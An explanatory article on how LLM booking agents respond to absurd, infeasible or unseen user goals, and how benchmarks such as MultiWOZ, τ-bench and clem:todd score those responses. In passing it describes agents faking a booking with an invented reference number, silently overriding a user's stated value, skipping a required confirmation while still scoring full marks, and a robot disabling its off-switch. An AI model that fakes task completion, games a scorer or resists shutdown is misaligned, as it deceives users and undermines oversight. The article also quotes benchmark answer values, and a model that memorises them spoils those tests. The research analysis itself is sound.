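# How LLM dialogue agents handle implausible or unseen user goals, and what counts as a correct response

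## User goals, dialogue agents and what can be odd about a request

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation in which a computer system helps a user reach a definite goal, such as booking a table, changing a flight or returning a purchase. Many of these systems now run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. Developers build and test the systems mostly with ordinary requests. There is less agreement about how a system should respond to a request that is new, absurd or impossible, or how tests should score the response.

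In *clem:todd*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) tested several assistants on deliberately unrealistic bookings, including a user's request for a restaurant table for minus 2 people. A human clerk would probably guess that the minus sign was a stray hyphen.

An assistant can respond to a request to book a table for −2 people in roughly seven ways. It can comply by sending −2 to the booking system. It can book for 2 through silent correction, which means replacing a value the user gave with a likelier one without telling the user. It can suggest 2 and book only after the user agrees, which is confirmed correction. It can ask how many people are coming, without suggesting an answer. It can offer an alternative, which makes little sense for −2 but is useful when the restaurant is full. It can decline and give the reason. Or it can pretend to have booked a table, perhaps giving an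 invented reference number.

An assistant that silently corrects a request and one that pretends to fulfil it may send the same cheerful message. The restaurant's records would differ, though, which is one reason tests of such assistants check the records as well as the messages.

### From a goal to a score

A test starts from a user goal, a written statement of what the user is supposed to want. The goal is made up of slots, which are fields that each take a value. For a restaurant booking, the slots include area, price range, food, day, time and number of people. The agent can reach the restaurant database only through tool calls, which are structured messages that name an operation and fill in its values. The tool schema formally lists the calls an agent may make and the values each call accepts.

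In the schema that Chalamalasetti and colleagues wrote, the number of people must be a whole number from 1 to 8, the area must be the centre or one of the four compass directions, and the day must be a day of the week. Any violation aborts the conversation, so an agent that passed on a user's request for −2 people unchanged would fail to book a table.

Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so the tests here use a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. The goal is given to the simulator but not to the agent. In the setup of Chalamalasetti and colleagues, the simulator writes an opening request and a controlling program passes it to the agent. The agent answers with a tool call that queries the database, attempts a booking or sends a message to the user. The conversation continues until the simulator writes "DONE" or it reaches 15 turns. The program then compares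 what the agent did with the ground truth, the annotated outcome used as the answer key.

That last comparison uses the goal as originally written. If an agent persuades the simulated user to drop a strange request, the resulting booking may be sensible but still differ from the answer key. A test produces a false failure when it scores an acceptable response as wrong, and a false pass when it scores an unacceptable one as right.

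### MultiWOZ

Two collections of tasks recur in this literature. The older is MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a set of 10,438 written conversations about visiting Cambridge. Crowd workers played both roles, a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. This setup is called "Wizard of Oz" because a hidden human does the job that a machine will later do. The clerk typed the tourist's wishes into a web form that queried a database, so the form's contents also record what the tourist had asked for at each point.

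A program drew the tourists' goals at random from an ontology, the list of all slots and their possible values, and turned them into instructions. In one sample goal, the tourist wants a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for 3 people and 5 nights from Monday, and then a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is no such restaurant. With some probability, the program deliberately set the first wishes so that nothing in the database matched, and the goal then included substitute values. The labels for the clerk's moves therefore include "not found" and "decline booking".

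So even this ordinary dataset contains requests that the clerk cannot meet, but each comes with a fallback. Budzianowski and colleagues also kept only fully successful dialogues in the validation and test sets, which leaves little room for conversations that rightly end with nothing booked.

The original scoring uses two main measures to assess the replies a model generates for the recorded conversations. The Inform rate is how often the system offers a suitable entity, such as a hotel or restaurant. The Success rate also requires the system to supply every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number. Later studies use live conversations based on the same goals. Chalamalasetti and colleagues used 117 test goals from a later release of the dataset, all ending in a booking, and added booking accuracy, which measures whether the agent completed the right reservation.

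### τ-bench

The other standard collection is *τ-bench*, built at the company Sierra (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It has 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. It extends the MultiWOZ design with a policy, a document of rules that the agent receives along with its tools. The airline's rules, for instance, limit a reservation to five passengers and forbid modifying basic economy flights.

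In one shop task the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she prefers whatever saves the most money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The fussiness is deliberate. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and rewrote the instruction until they were satisfied that it allowed only one final state of the database (auditors have since found errors in some of the answers). The score of a conversation is then a product:

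$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In the example, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages to the customer.

This way of scoring correctly gives 0 to an agent that only claims to have returned the bottle, because the database hasn't changed. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the return without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still get 1. Similarly, an agent that silently corrects a request can leave the same database as one that confirms the correction with the user. And when the right answer is to refuse and change nothing, an agent that does nothing at all also leaves the correct database.

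Because the simulated user phrases things differently each time, Yao and colleagues also run each task repeatedly and report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For a task where the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, they estimate this chance as $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, then average the estimates over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 4 trials has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 0.5.

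### What "out of distribution" means

Researchers often describe strange inputs as "out of distribution". The term has an exact meaning in machine learning. A model learns from examples drawn from some probability distribution over inputs *X* and correct outputs *Y*, and later meets examples drawn from another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the condition as

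$$P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$$

where *tr* stands for training and *te* for test. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates several ways in which this can happen. The inputs may change while the rule that links them to correct outputs stays put, as when a booking agent suddenly gets a lot of large parties. Or the rule itself may change, as when an airline bans a kind of rebooking that it used to allow, so that yesterday's right answer is wrong today.

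Strictly, the phrase refers to a difference between two distributions, not to a single request. People who apply it to one request usually mean that the request would have been very improbable in training. Showing this requires knowing what the training data were, and for most large language models nobody outside the developer knows. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) notes that many providers no longer disclose their training data in detail, so test material may overlap with it unnoticed. The training corpora are also so large, according to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), that it is difficult to define what a model has not been trained on.

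There are ways around this, but they have drawbacks. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that they expected to contain no typing errors, so they could treat any typing error as new to it. However, people don't use that model for tasks such as booking flights. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead uses how often a fact appears in a public corpus as a proxy for how often models have encountered it, so it treats its findings as associations.

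An unseen goal is a plausible goal whose combination of values does not occur in the reference dataset. Chalamalasetti and colleagues generated 120 such goals and checked that none of the exact combinations occurred in MultiWOZ. This check does not establish that the goals are unlike anything in a model's training data. The model may have read thousands of similar bookings elsewhere on the web, and it may have read MultiWOZ itself, which has been public since 2018.

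Many possible user goals never appear in MultiWOZ. In the tool schema described above, a hotel booking involves 5 areas, 3 price ranges, 2 types of lodging, yes or no for internet and for parking, 5 star ratings, 8 party sizes, 7 days and 8 lengths of stay. These make 268,800 combinations, not counting the choice of hotel, so a dataset of about ten thousand conversations must miss nearly all of them.

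Chalamalasetti and colleagues meant the unrealistic goals to be unlike training data. In one, the user wants a dragon for travel to London. But dragons that carry people are common in fiction, and language models have presumably been trained on a lot of it. Dragons must be rare in booking forms, however. It is safer to call these goals "implausible", meaning that users would very rarely have them, whether or not they can be met. Judging that requires no knowledge of the training data.

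### Seven kinds of odd request

What the agent should do depends less on how rare a request is than on the obstacle to fulfilling it. Odd requests fall into seven kinds, grouped by that obstacle.

| Kind | Example | What stands in the way | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of ordinary values | A guesthouse in the north with parking, for 7 people and 6 nights from Wednesday | Nothing, if there is a room | Comply |
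| Unusual but possible | A man travelling alone wants 8 train tickets | Nothing | Comply, perhaps after checking the number |
| Invalid value | A table for minus 2 people | The slot does not accept the value | Propose a correction, or ask |
| No match in the database | An Australasian restaurant in the centre, when there is none | The data | Report this and offer an alternative |
| Outside the service | A taxi, from an agent that books only hotels, restaurants and trains | No tool exists for it | Decline and point elsewhere |
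| Forbidden by policy | A change to a basic economy flight | A rule | Decline with the reason, and mention any permitted route |
| Meaningless | A table at "half past the restaurant" | Nobody can tell what the user wants | Ask |

The last five requests are infeasible, meaning that the available tools, data or rules do not allow the agent to fulfil them as they stand. The lone traveller's request for eight tickets is rare but feasible, since he may be buying for friends who will join the train later. An agent that cuts his order to one ticket is over-correcting, which means treating something the user meant as a mistake. It is reasonable to treat a request for minus 2 people as a mistake, because it has almost no possible literal meaning.

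The best reply varies even among invalid values. If the schema permits parties of 1 to 8, it treats 9 people and minus 2 people as equally invalid. But a party of 9 is plausible, so the agent should explain the limit and perhaps suggest two tables, rather than propose a likelier number. A request with no match in the database is normally not a mistake either. If a user asks for Australasian food and there is none, the agent should say so first, and may then offer British food as a substitute.

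Yao and colleagues have their airline agent treat requests that break the rules differently from requests outside the service. It must deny what the policy forbids, and transfer the user to a human only if it cannot handle the request with its own actions. A transfer would not help every refused customer, since some rules also bind human agents. Under the policy, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers in a reservation.

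A rule is also easier to break than a schema. According to the airline policy, the software does not check whether a flight may be changed, so a forbidden change can go through if the agent requests it. But a rule may still leave the agent a permitted way to meet the customer's goal. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wants to change the destination of a basic economy booking. The agent is not allowed to modify the booking, but the customer made it less than 24 hours ago, so the agent can offer to cancel it and make a new one.

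Absurd requests fall under several of the rows above, depending on which slot holds the absurd value, so they are not an eighth kind. Among the unrealistic values that Chalamalasetti and colleagues used, "middle of ocean" as an area is invalid because it is not one of the schema's five areas. "Rotten" as a type of food passes the schema, which takes any text in that slot, but presumably finds no match in the database. The dragon is outside the service. "Someday" as a day of travel is more vague than absurd, and the natural reply is to ask which day. "Yesterday" is riskier because the schema takes weekdays without dates. On a Tuesday, an agent could turn "yesterday" into "monday" and make a valid booking for a train six days later.

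## When correcting a user is justified, and why models favour the familiar

A clerk who hears "a table for minus 2" and writes down 2 is guessing what the caller meant. The guess is a good one if callers say "minus 2" by mistake much more often than on purpose, and if a wrong guess would do little harm. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have a formula for the likelihood of a slip, and decision theory also takes the harm into account.

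### How people read sentences that make no sense

The formula belongs to a theory called noisy-channel inference. A speaker intends one message, something corrupts it on the way (a slip of the tongue, a typing error, a bad phone line), and the listener works backwards from what arrived. Applied to user goals, it reads

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

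The prior, P(goal), is how common the goal is before the user has said anything. The likelihood, P(words | goal), is how often a person with that goal would use those words, including by mistake. The probability of each candidate goal given the words is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all candidate goals.

*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tested whether people read this way by showing participants sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asking whether the daughter received anything. The literal answer is no, because the candle received the daughter, but someone who assumes a missing "to" answers yes. *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants chose the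 plausible reading 30% to 50% of the time when a single missing or extra word could explain the sentence, but less than 10% of the time for "The ball kicked the girl", which needs two such edits.

People also more readily assumed that a speaker had dropped a word than added one, as the formula predicts. A speaker can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could add almost any word in the language, so any particular addition is less likely. Participants corrected implausible sentences more often when Gibson and colleagues put more errors into the surrounding sentences.

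The formula's accuracy depends on its list of possible errors. Zhan and colleagues describe later experiments in which people readily undid swaps, as in "The package fell from the floor to the table", which the 2013 list didn't allow for. The same problem can arise in a train booking, since a user can easily swap the two stations. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a rival account, on which people understand the odd sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer the question. That dispute matters less for an agent, which can use the formula as a standard for good guessing however people arrive at their guesses.

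In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) also tested the candle sentences on the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. It gave the plausible reading 92% of the time when "to" was missing and 56% of the time when there was an extra "to". It had the same asymmetry as people but seems to have corrected more, although the comparison is rough because Cai and colleagues changed some of the materials. Vicuna, a smaller open model, had rates of 54% and 47%, a difference that could be chance.

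Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked seven later models about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gave the literal reading nearly every time. However, Emura and Sugawara had first dropped the sentence types on which models scored below 80%, including the candle-and-daughter type for all seven.

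They also counted the literal reading as correct. In a follow-up to the 2013 study, by contrast, the instructions were to answer according to what the speaker probably intended. A model that repairs the sentence would lose points under literal scoring but not under the follow-up's instructions.

### Minus 2, worked through

Here is the formula applied to a user who types "−2" as the number of people. The figures are illustrative.

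| What the user means | P(goal) | P("−2" given the goal) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party of 2, with a stray dash | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | about 80% |
| A party of 12, with one wrong key | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 | about 0.5% |
| Minus 2, as a joke or a test | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | about 20% |

Only one user in 10,000 is joking or testing the system, but when a user types "−2" for the size of their table, the probability that they are doing so rises to a fifth. These users type "−2" every time, while someone who wants a table for 2 types it once in a thousand bookings.

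Now suppose that a question costs the user 1 unit of trouble and a wrong booking costs 20. Booking for 2 without asking goes wrong about 20% of the time, so its expected cost is about 4. Asking costs 1, so the agent should ask. More generally, if the answer to a question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{error}) > \frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

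which is 5% here.

Booking straight away becomes better than asking if errors do little harm. If the user can undo a booking with one tap, so that the loss from a wrong one is only 3, the expected loss from booking is about 0.6. Booking also becomes better if something nearly rules out the odd reading. Suppose the agent serves a company's internal travel desk, where one user in a million would joke about this. The probability of a party of 2 rises to about 99%, and the expected loss from booking falls to about 0.17, even if the loss from an error is 20.

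An agent that corrects the user should still say so. The message "Booked for 2 people" takes almost no effort and lets the user catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix. When asking is better than correcting, "Did you mean 2?" is usually a better question than "How many people?", since four in five users can answer yes.

### Why a test can punish a sensible correction

In a test that contains only absurd goals, a simulated user who asks for minus 2 always does so deliberately, because minus 2 is in the assigned goal. The agent is not told this. If it judges by what is likely in ordinary service and treats the dash as a typo, as some agents did in the tests by Chalamalasetti and colleagues, its reasoning is sound but its response does not match the answer key.

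The odds depend quite heavily on the prior. With the figures above, if one user in 2,500 really meant minus 2, the minus sign would be as likely to be deliberate as to be a stray dash.

People adjust to this kind of change. According to MIT News' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*, readers in the 2013 study became less inclined to assume errors when a growing share of the sentences were nonsensical. That study compared different people in experiments of different lengths, which might have explained the result. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both and still found that people who saw more implausible sentences took them more literally. An agent that starts each test conversation with no memory of the last one has no chance to adjust in this way.

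A fairer test would mix the cases. If half of the simulated users who typed "−2" wanted a table for 2 and the other half meant −2, an agent that always corrected the number would fail half the time, and so would one that never corrected it. An agent that asked users what they meant could get every case right.

### Assistance games

So far the agent has made a single choice. Assistance games extend the reasoning to a whole interaction. A user and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the user knows what earns it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the quantity that both should maximise as the expected sum of the rewards at each step, with later ones counting for less:

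$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each reward $r_t$ depends on the situation at step $t$, what the human and the assistant do at that step, and the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. Chalamalasetti and colleagues describe task-oriented dialogue in these terms, with the agent trying to infer what the user wants.

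In such a game, the assistant benefits from finding out what the user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants on people's ratings of their replies. They argue that this method discourages clarifying questions because it rewards replies that look good on their own.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a simple model in which a robot can act at once or first give a human the chance to stop it. In the restaurant example, the agent can book for 2 or first propose 2 to the user. Suppose a correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and 2 is the right number 80% of the time. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the agent proposes 2 and the user rejects it whenever it is wrong, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the inconvenience of the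 question. An agent that already knew the right number would gain nothing from proposing it, so the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty.

The value of proposing also depends on how attentive the user is. If a tired user taps "yes" to everything, proposing is worth only 6 − 1 = 5, less than booking outright. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a general result of this kind. The robot never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even that may not be enough.

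Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in an environment based on Minecraft, where the assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are over 10^400 possible plans. When their assistant makes the walls too high and the player breaks one block, the assistant removes the other extra blocks. With its help, simulated players needed 158 building actions on average, compared with 200 when building alone. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Uncertainty about the user's goal can therefore lead to a useless assistant as well as a careful one.

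*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that talk. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, works out how much better the agent could act after hearing it, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks only if doing so still comes out better than acting now.

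This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure. An agent might not know whether "−2" was a joke or a test, but it needn't ask if it would decline the booking either way.

On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. When simulated users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often determined that a question would add nothing, the same reversal as in the restaurant example. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had them reason more.

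### Do models ask when it pays?

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a block-building game with explicit scoring. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. A builder who asks and then builds correctly therefore gets 5 points, while one who guesses gets 20*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the probability of being right. Guessing is better only if *p* is above 0.75.

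The instructions come from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Pia leaves out a colour or a number only when the builder can infer it from the previous step. Lisa also leaves out details, but the obvious inference is wrong in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Once the builder has learned this, the best policy is to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia.

None of the three models came close to that. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Yet when the models rated their own confidence in a separate experiment, all three gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. GPT-5.1 had the largest drop, even though it asked the fewest questions.

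Models do seem to respond to some kinds of doubt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked questions more often when they were less sure which puzzle piece the user meant, and they named the piece in doubt in almost all their questions. The models in the block game also noticed gaps in an instruction, but they didn't take enough account of who had given it.

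### People with rare but real wishes

A language model agent gets much of its prior from text, and such a prior can match ordinary readers' expectations well. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses language models' sentence probabilities as the prior in the noisy-channel formula, and the results help explain how acceptable people find certain anomalous sentences. But what most people expect can be a poor guide to what an unusual person wants.

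Suppose 1,000 people travelling alone each order eight train tickets, 990 by mistake and 10 because they are buying for friends. With the costs used above, asking everyone adds up to 1,000 units, while cutting every order to one ticket adds up to only 200, so the cost rule favours correcting them all. But the 10 people buying for friends bear all 200 units, and they'll bear them again next time. The objection from autonomy is that they are entitled to decide how many tickets they buy, and that sparing everyone else a question doesn't justify overriding them.

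Something similar happens between people. In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) had two speakers record implausible sentences with and without a strong foreign accent. Listeners repaired the accented versions more often, at least where one small edit was enough. Gibson, Tan and colleagues regard this as an advantage for non-native speakers, who get the benefit of the doubt. However, it helps only speakers who have made a slip, and it harms those who meant the implausible sentence.

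Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment by Lev-Ari in which such a repair went wrong. Listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". In the local dialect, "ferry" sounds like "fairy". The speaker meant the ferry on the screen, which also showed a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners clicked on the mermaid more often when the speaker was a non-native who had made mistakes earlier.

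Much of the reply to the objection is already in the formula, which does not require a prior taken from the majority. Wu and Cai argue that what a listener expects someone to mean and how far the listener trusts their wording should both depend on the particular person. For example, if a customer bought and used eight tickets last month, the agent has reason to believe their next order.

When a user repeats an input, that is also evidence that they meant it. Suppose the agent asks about "−2" and the user types "−2" again. If slips are independent, the chance of two stray dashes is 0.001 × 0.001, and the probability that the user means "−2" rises from about 20% to over 99%. (With a broken keyboard, the slips might not be independent.) An agent that silently corrects the first "−2" doesn't get this evidence, because it never asks.

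The decision rule can also penalise overriding a real wish more heavily. If the penalty is 200 instead of 20, a 1% risk of overriding a real wish has an expected penalty of 2, so the agent should ask all 1,000 travellers.

This reply works best for customers who have used the service before. For a first-time caller, a guess about what this person is likely to mean tends to become a guess about what people with this accent are likely to mean, which still favours the majority, only within a smaller group. People with unusual wishes will also still have to answer more questions than everyone else, though that is a much smaller burden than getting the wrong tickets. The objection is much stronger for a request for eight tickets than for a booking for minus 2 people, which no restaurant could grant.

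### Why models lean towards the familiar

An agent that has weighed the odds may have a good reason to prefer a common reading. But a language model might also drift towards common values because most of its training consists of predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that, because of this training, a model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer.

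"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do better when the correct answer is more probable text. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. When it reversed the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters when there were 30, but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text. This error resembles silent correction, because GPT-4 gave a common number in place of a nearby, less common one without comment.

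The input's probability mattered less than the output's. If the same is true of booking agents, they are probably more likely to make mistakes when writing an unusual value into a tool call than when reading the request.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the argument behind these predictions as a Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction. The analysis uses the same noisy-channel formula, with the right answer in place of the user's goal. If a model decoded a cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, and it wouldn't matter how common that answer was. If the decoding is imperfect, other answers remain possible. Suppose it favours the right word over a similar one by 50 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common in text. The model would then favour the wrong word by 2 to 1.

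McCoy and colleagues showed that the probability of the answer affected the accuracy of those two models, on tasks chosen to be hard enough to cause errors. Their explanation goes beyond this result. They conjecture that next-word prediction shapes models more than instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, but they did not analyse instruction tuning. Applying their explanation to booking agents is another conjecture, because none of their tasks involved making a booking.

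A pull towards probable output hardly explains why an agent tells the user "minus 2 looks like a typo", because the agent has read and repeated the unusual value correctly. The agent may have learned to query odd numbers from examples of people doing so. The pull is a more promising explanation when an agent books for 2 without remark, or when a model gives the well-known answer to an altered puzzle.

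Later models may favour the familiar less, judging by how literally o3-mini and o4-mini read the sentences about bartenders and cocktails. But when Emura and Sugawara inserted sums into those sentences for the models to solve at the same time, both models became slightly less accurate on the implausible sentences, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell more. A long booking with several parts might have a similar effect, though handling one is rather different from solving sums scattered between the words of a sentence.

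## Simulated bookings with unseen and absurd goals

If a test contains only absurd goals, an agent can reason well about what a user probably means and still score low. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report this problem in *clem:todd*, the study that included the table for minus 2 people. They presented it in August 2025 at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research, whose proceedings list it under Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025). All the models they tested date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do, but the design of the test is still instructive.

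### How the test runs

A program called the game master runs each conversation. The agent has to put even a question such as "Which day?" into a tool call named "followup". If the agent leaves out a required field or makes two calls at once, the game master aborts the conversation and the agent fails the task.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues built three kinds of agent, but they report results on the new goals only for the simplest, in which a single model does everything. The other two divide the work among separate model calls that identify the user's intention, extract the slot values and write the reply. One of those calls has strict instructions to extract only what the user explicitly said, so these agents might treat absurd values more literally.

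Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, played the user in every conversation about the new goals. Chalamalasetti and colleagues chose it after trying six models in the role, and the choice strongly affects booking accuracy. With the same agent and the same 60 single-booking tasks, accuracy ranged from 0.42 when the smallest Llama model played the user to 1.00 when the largest did. Qwen2.5-32B reached 0.95, needed much less computing power than the largest Llama, and sounded more natural. A single annotator compared each model's conversations with human-written ones for the same goals, and preferred Qwen's in 19 of 50 cases and the large Llama's in 8 of 50. Nobody tested how consistently either model would stick to a strange goal.

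### The two new sets of goals

Each new set has 120 goals, half for a single booking (a restaurant, a hotel or a train) and half for two bookings of different kinds. The unseen goals combine ordinary values in ways that do not occur in MultiWOZ. Chalamalasetti and colleagues call the absurd goals "unrealistic", and created them by keeping the slot names but replacing the values. Besides "middle of ocean", "rotten", "someday" and "yesterday", the new values included "top of volcano" as an area, "dungeon" and "wormhole" as types of hotel, and "leftover" as a type of food. A program combined these values at random and put them into the same sentence templates used for the unseen goals.

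The two new sets have the same size, structure and wording and differ mainly in their values, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The comparison with the 117 original tasks is less controlled because those goals came from MultiWOZ with their own phrasing. A difference in scores might come from the wording or the mix of constraints rather than from the novelty of the combinations.

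Because values are drawn at random, one goal can also contain several absurd ones, such as a booking for a dungeon in the middle of the ocean, starting yesterday. A booking counts only if every value is right. If an agent preserved each absurd value 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would preserve all three in such a goal only about 34% of the time.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) creates awkward goals from the same source in a milder way. It takes real entries from the MultiWOZ database and assigns random values to some of the user's requirements, which can leave no matching entry. It labels the resulting goals "impossible" and uses them to study how simulated users cope with failure. Chalamalasetti and colleagues don't label their absurd goals this way, and they score agents on whether they complete the booking.

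### The scores

Each cell below gives the inform score, which is how often the agent offered the correct restaurant, hotel or train, and then booking accuracy.

| Agent's model | 117 original tasks | 120 unseen goals | 120 absurd goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.07 |
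| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.02 |

A seventh model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored zero throughout. Chalamalasetti and colleagues report that most conversations with the smallest models ended early because of format errors, so their low scores are weak evidence of how these models handle absurd requests.

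The three largest models made fewer correct bookings with absurd goals than with unseen ones, and the drop is far more than chance could explain. GPT-4o went from 77 correct bookings to 40, Qwen2.5-32B from 77 to 21, and Llama-3.3-70B from 65 to 8.

It is much less clear that unseen goals are harder than the original ones, because the three small models in the table did better on them and the published figures for the original tasks are inconsistent. For GPT-4o, the breakdown by type of booking adds up to about 83 correct bookings out of 117, or 0.71, but the overall figure is 0.81. GPT-4o did clearly worse on unseen goals if 0.81 is right, but the difference could easily be chance if 0.71 is. For Qwen2.5-32B, the breakdown adds up to 90, or 0.77, but the overall figure is 0.71, so the breakdown makes unseen goals look harder by comparison than the overall figure does.

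The third score, "success", is harder to interpret. Chalamalasetti and colleagues leave it out for the original tasks because the MultiWOZ version depends on requests for details such as a phone number, which those bookings don't involve. They report it for both new sets without defining it again. GPT-4o's success score is almost the same on unseen goals (0.38) and absurd ones (0.35), although its booking accuracy is half as high on absurd goals. Booking accuracy is the better guide because it has a definition.

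### Minus 2 and the dungeon

Chalamalasetti and colleagues describe two ways agents often handled absurd requests. They print no transcripts, but their description and the test's rules are enough to reconstruct the main steps.

In the first case, the simulated user's goal includes a table for −2 people, and the user asks for one. The agent uses the "followup" call to reply that the negative number is probably a typo. The user accepts this and changes the number. If the agent then books a table for 2, it receives a reference number and passes it on to the user, who writes "DONE". The game master compares the booking with the original goal and scores the conversation as a failure because the booking is for 2 people and the answer key has −2.

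This is a confirmed correction, and the agent's instructions favoured it. The agent was instructed not to assume details and to ask the user for clarification when necessary. The simulated user's behaviour is harder to justify. It was instructed to keep to the task and leave names and terms exactly as given, except that it could accept a train at a slightly different time. Nothing in its prompt covered an agent that doubts the goal. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) requires a valid simulated user not to contradict constraints it has already stated, and this one would probably break that rule.

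In the second case, the user wants to stay in a dungeon in the middle of the ocean. The agent steers the user towards more conventional hotels, and if the user accepts one, the booking again differs from the answer key.

Asking for a dungeon lowers the score in the same way as asking for minus 2, but it is a different problem. Someone who types "−2" may well have meant 2, but hardly anyone types "dungeon" by mistake for "guesthouse", so the agent is offering a substitute for something it can't supply. This is good service if the agent first explains that it has no dungeons, and worse if it ignores the request and moves on. Chalamalasetti and colleagues don't report which the agents did. A user might also have a themed hotel in mind, in which case the best response is to ask.

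MultiWOZ supplies substitute values for when a user's first request can't be met, but Chalamalasetti and colleagues mention none for the absurd goals. A simulated user who accepts an ordinary hotel is therefore making up a preference, and the agent can't get credit under the answer key for satisfying it.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues call both kinds of exchange "human-like" and still count them as failures.

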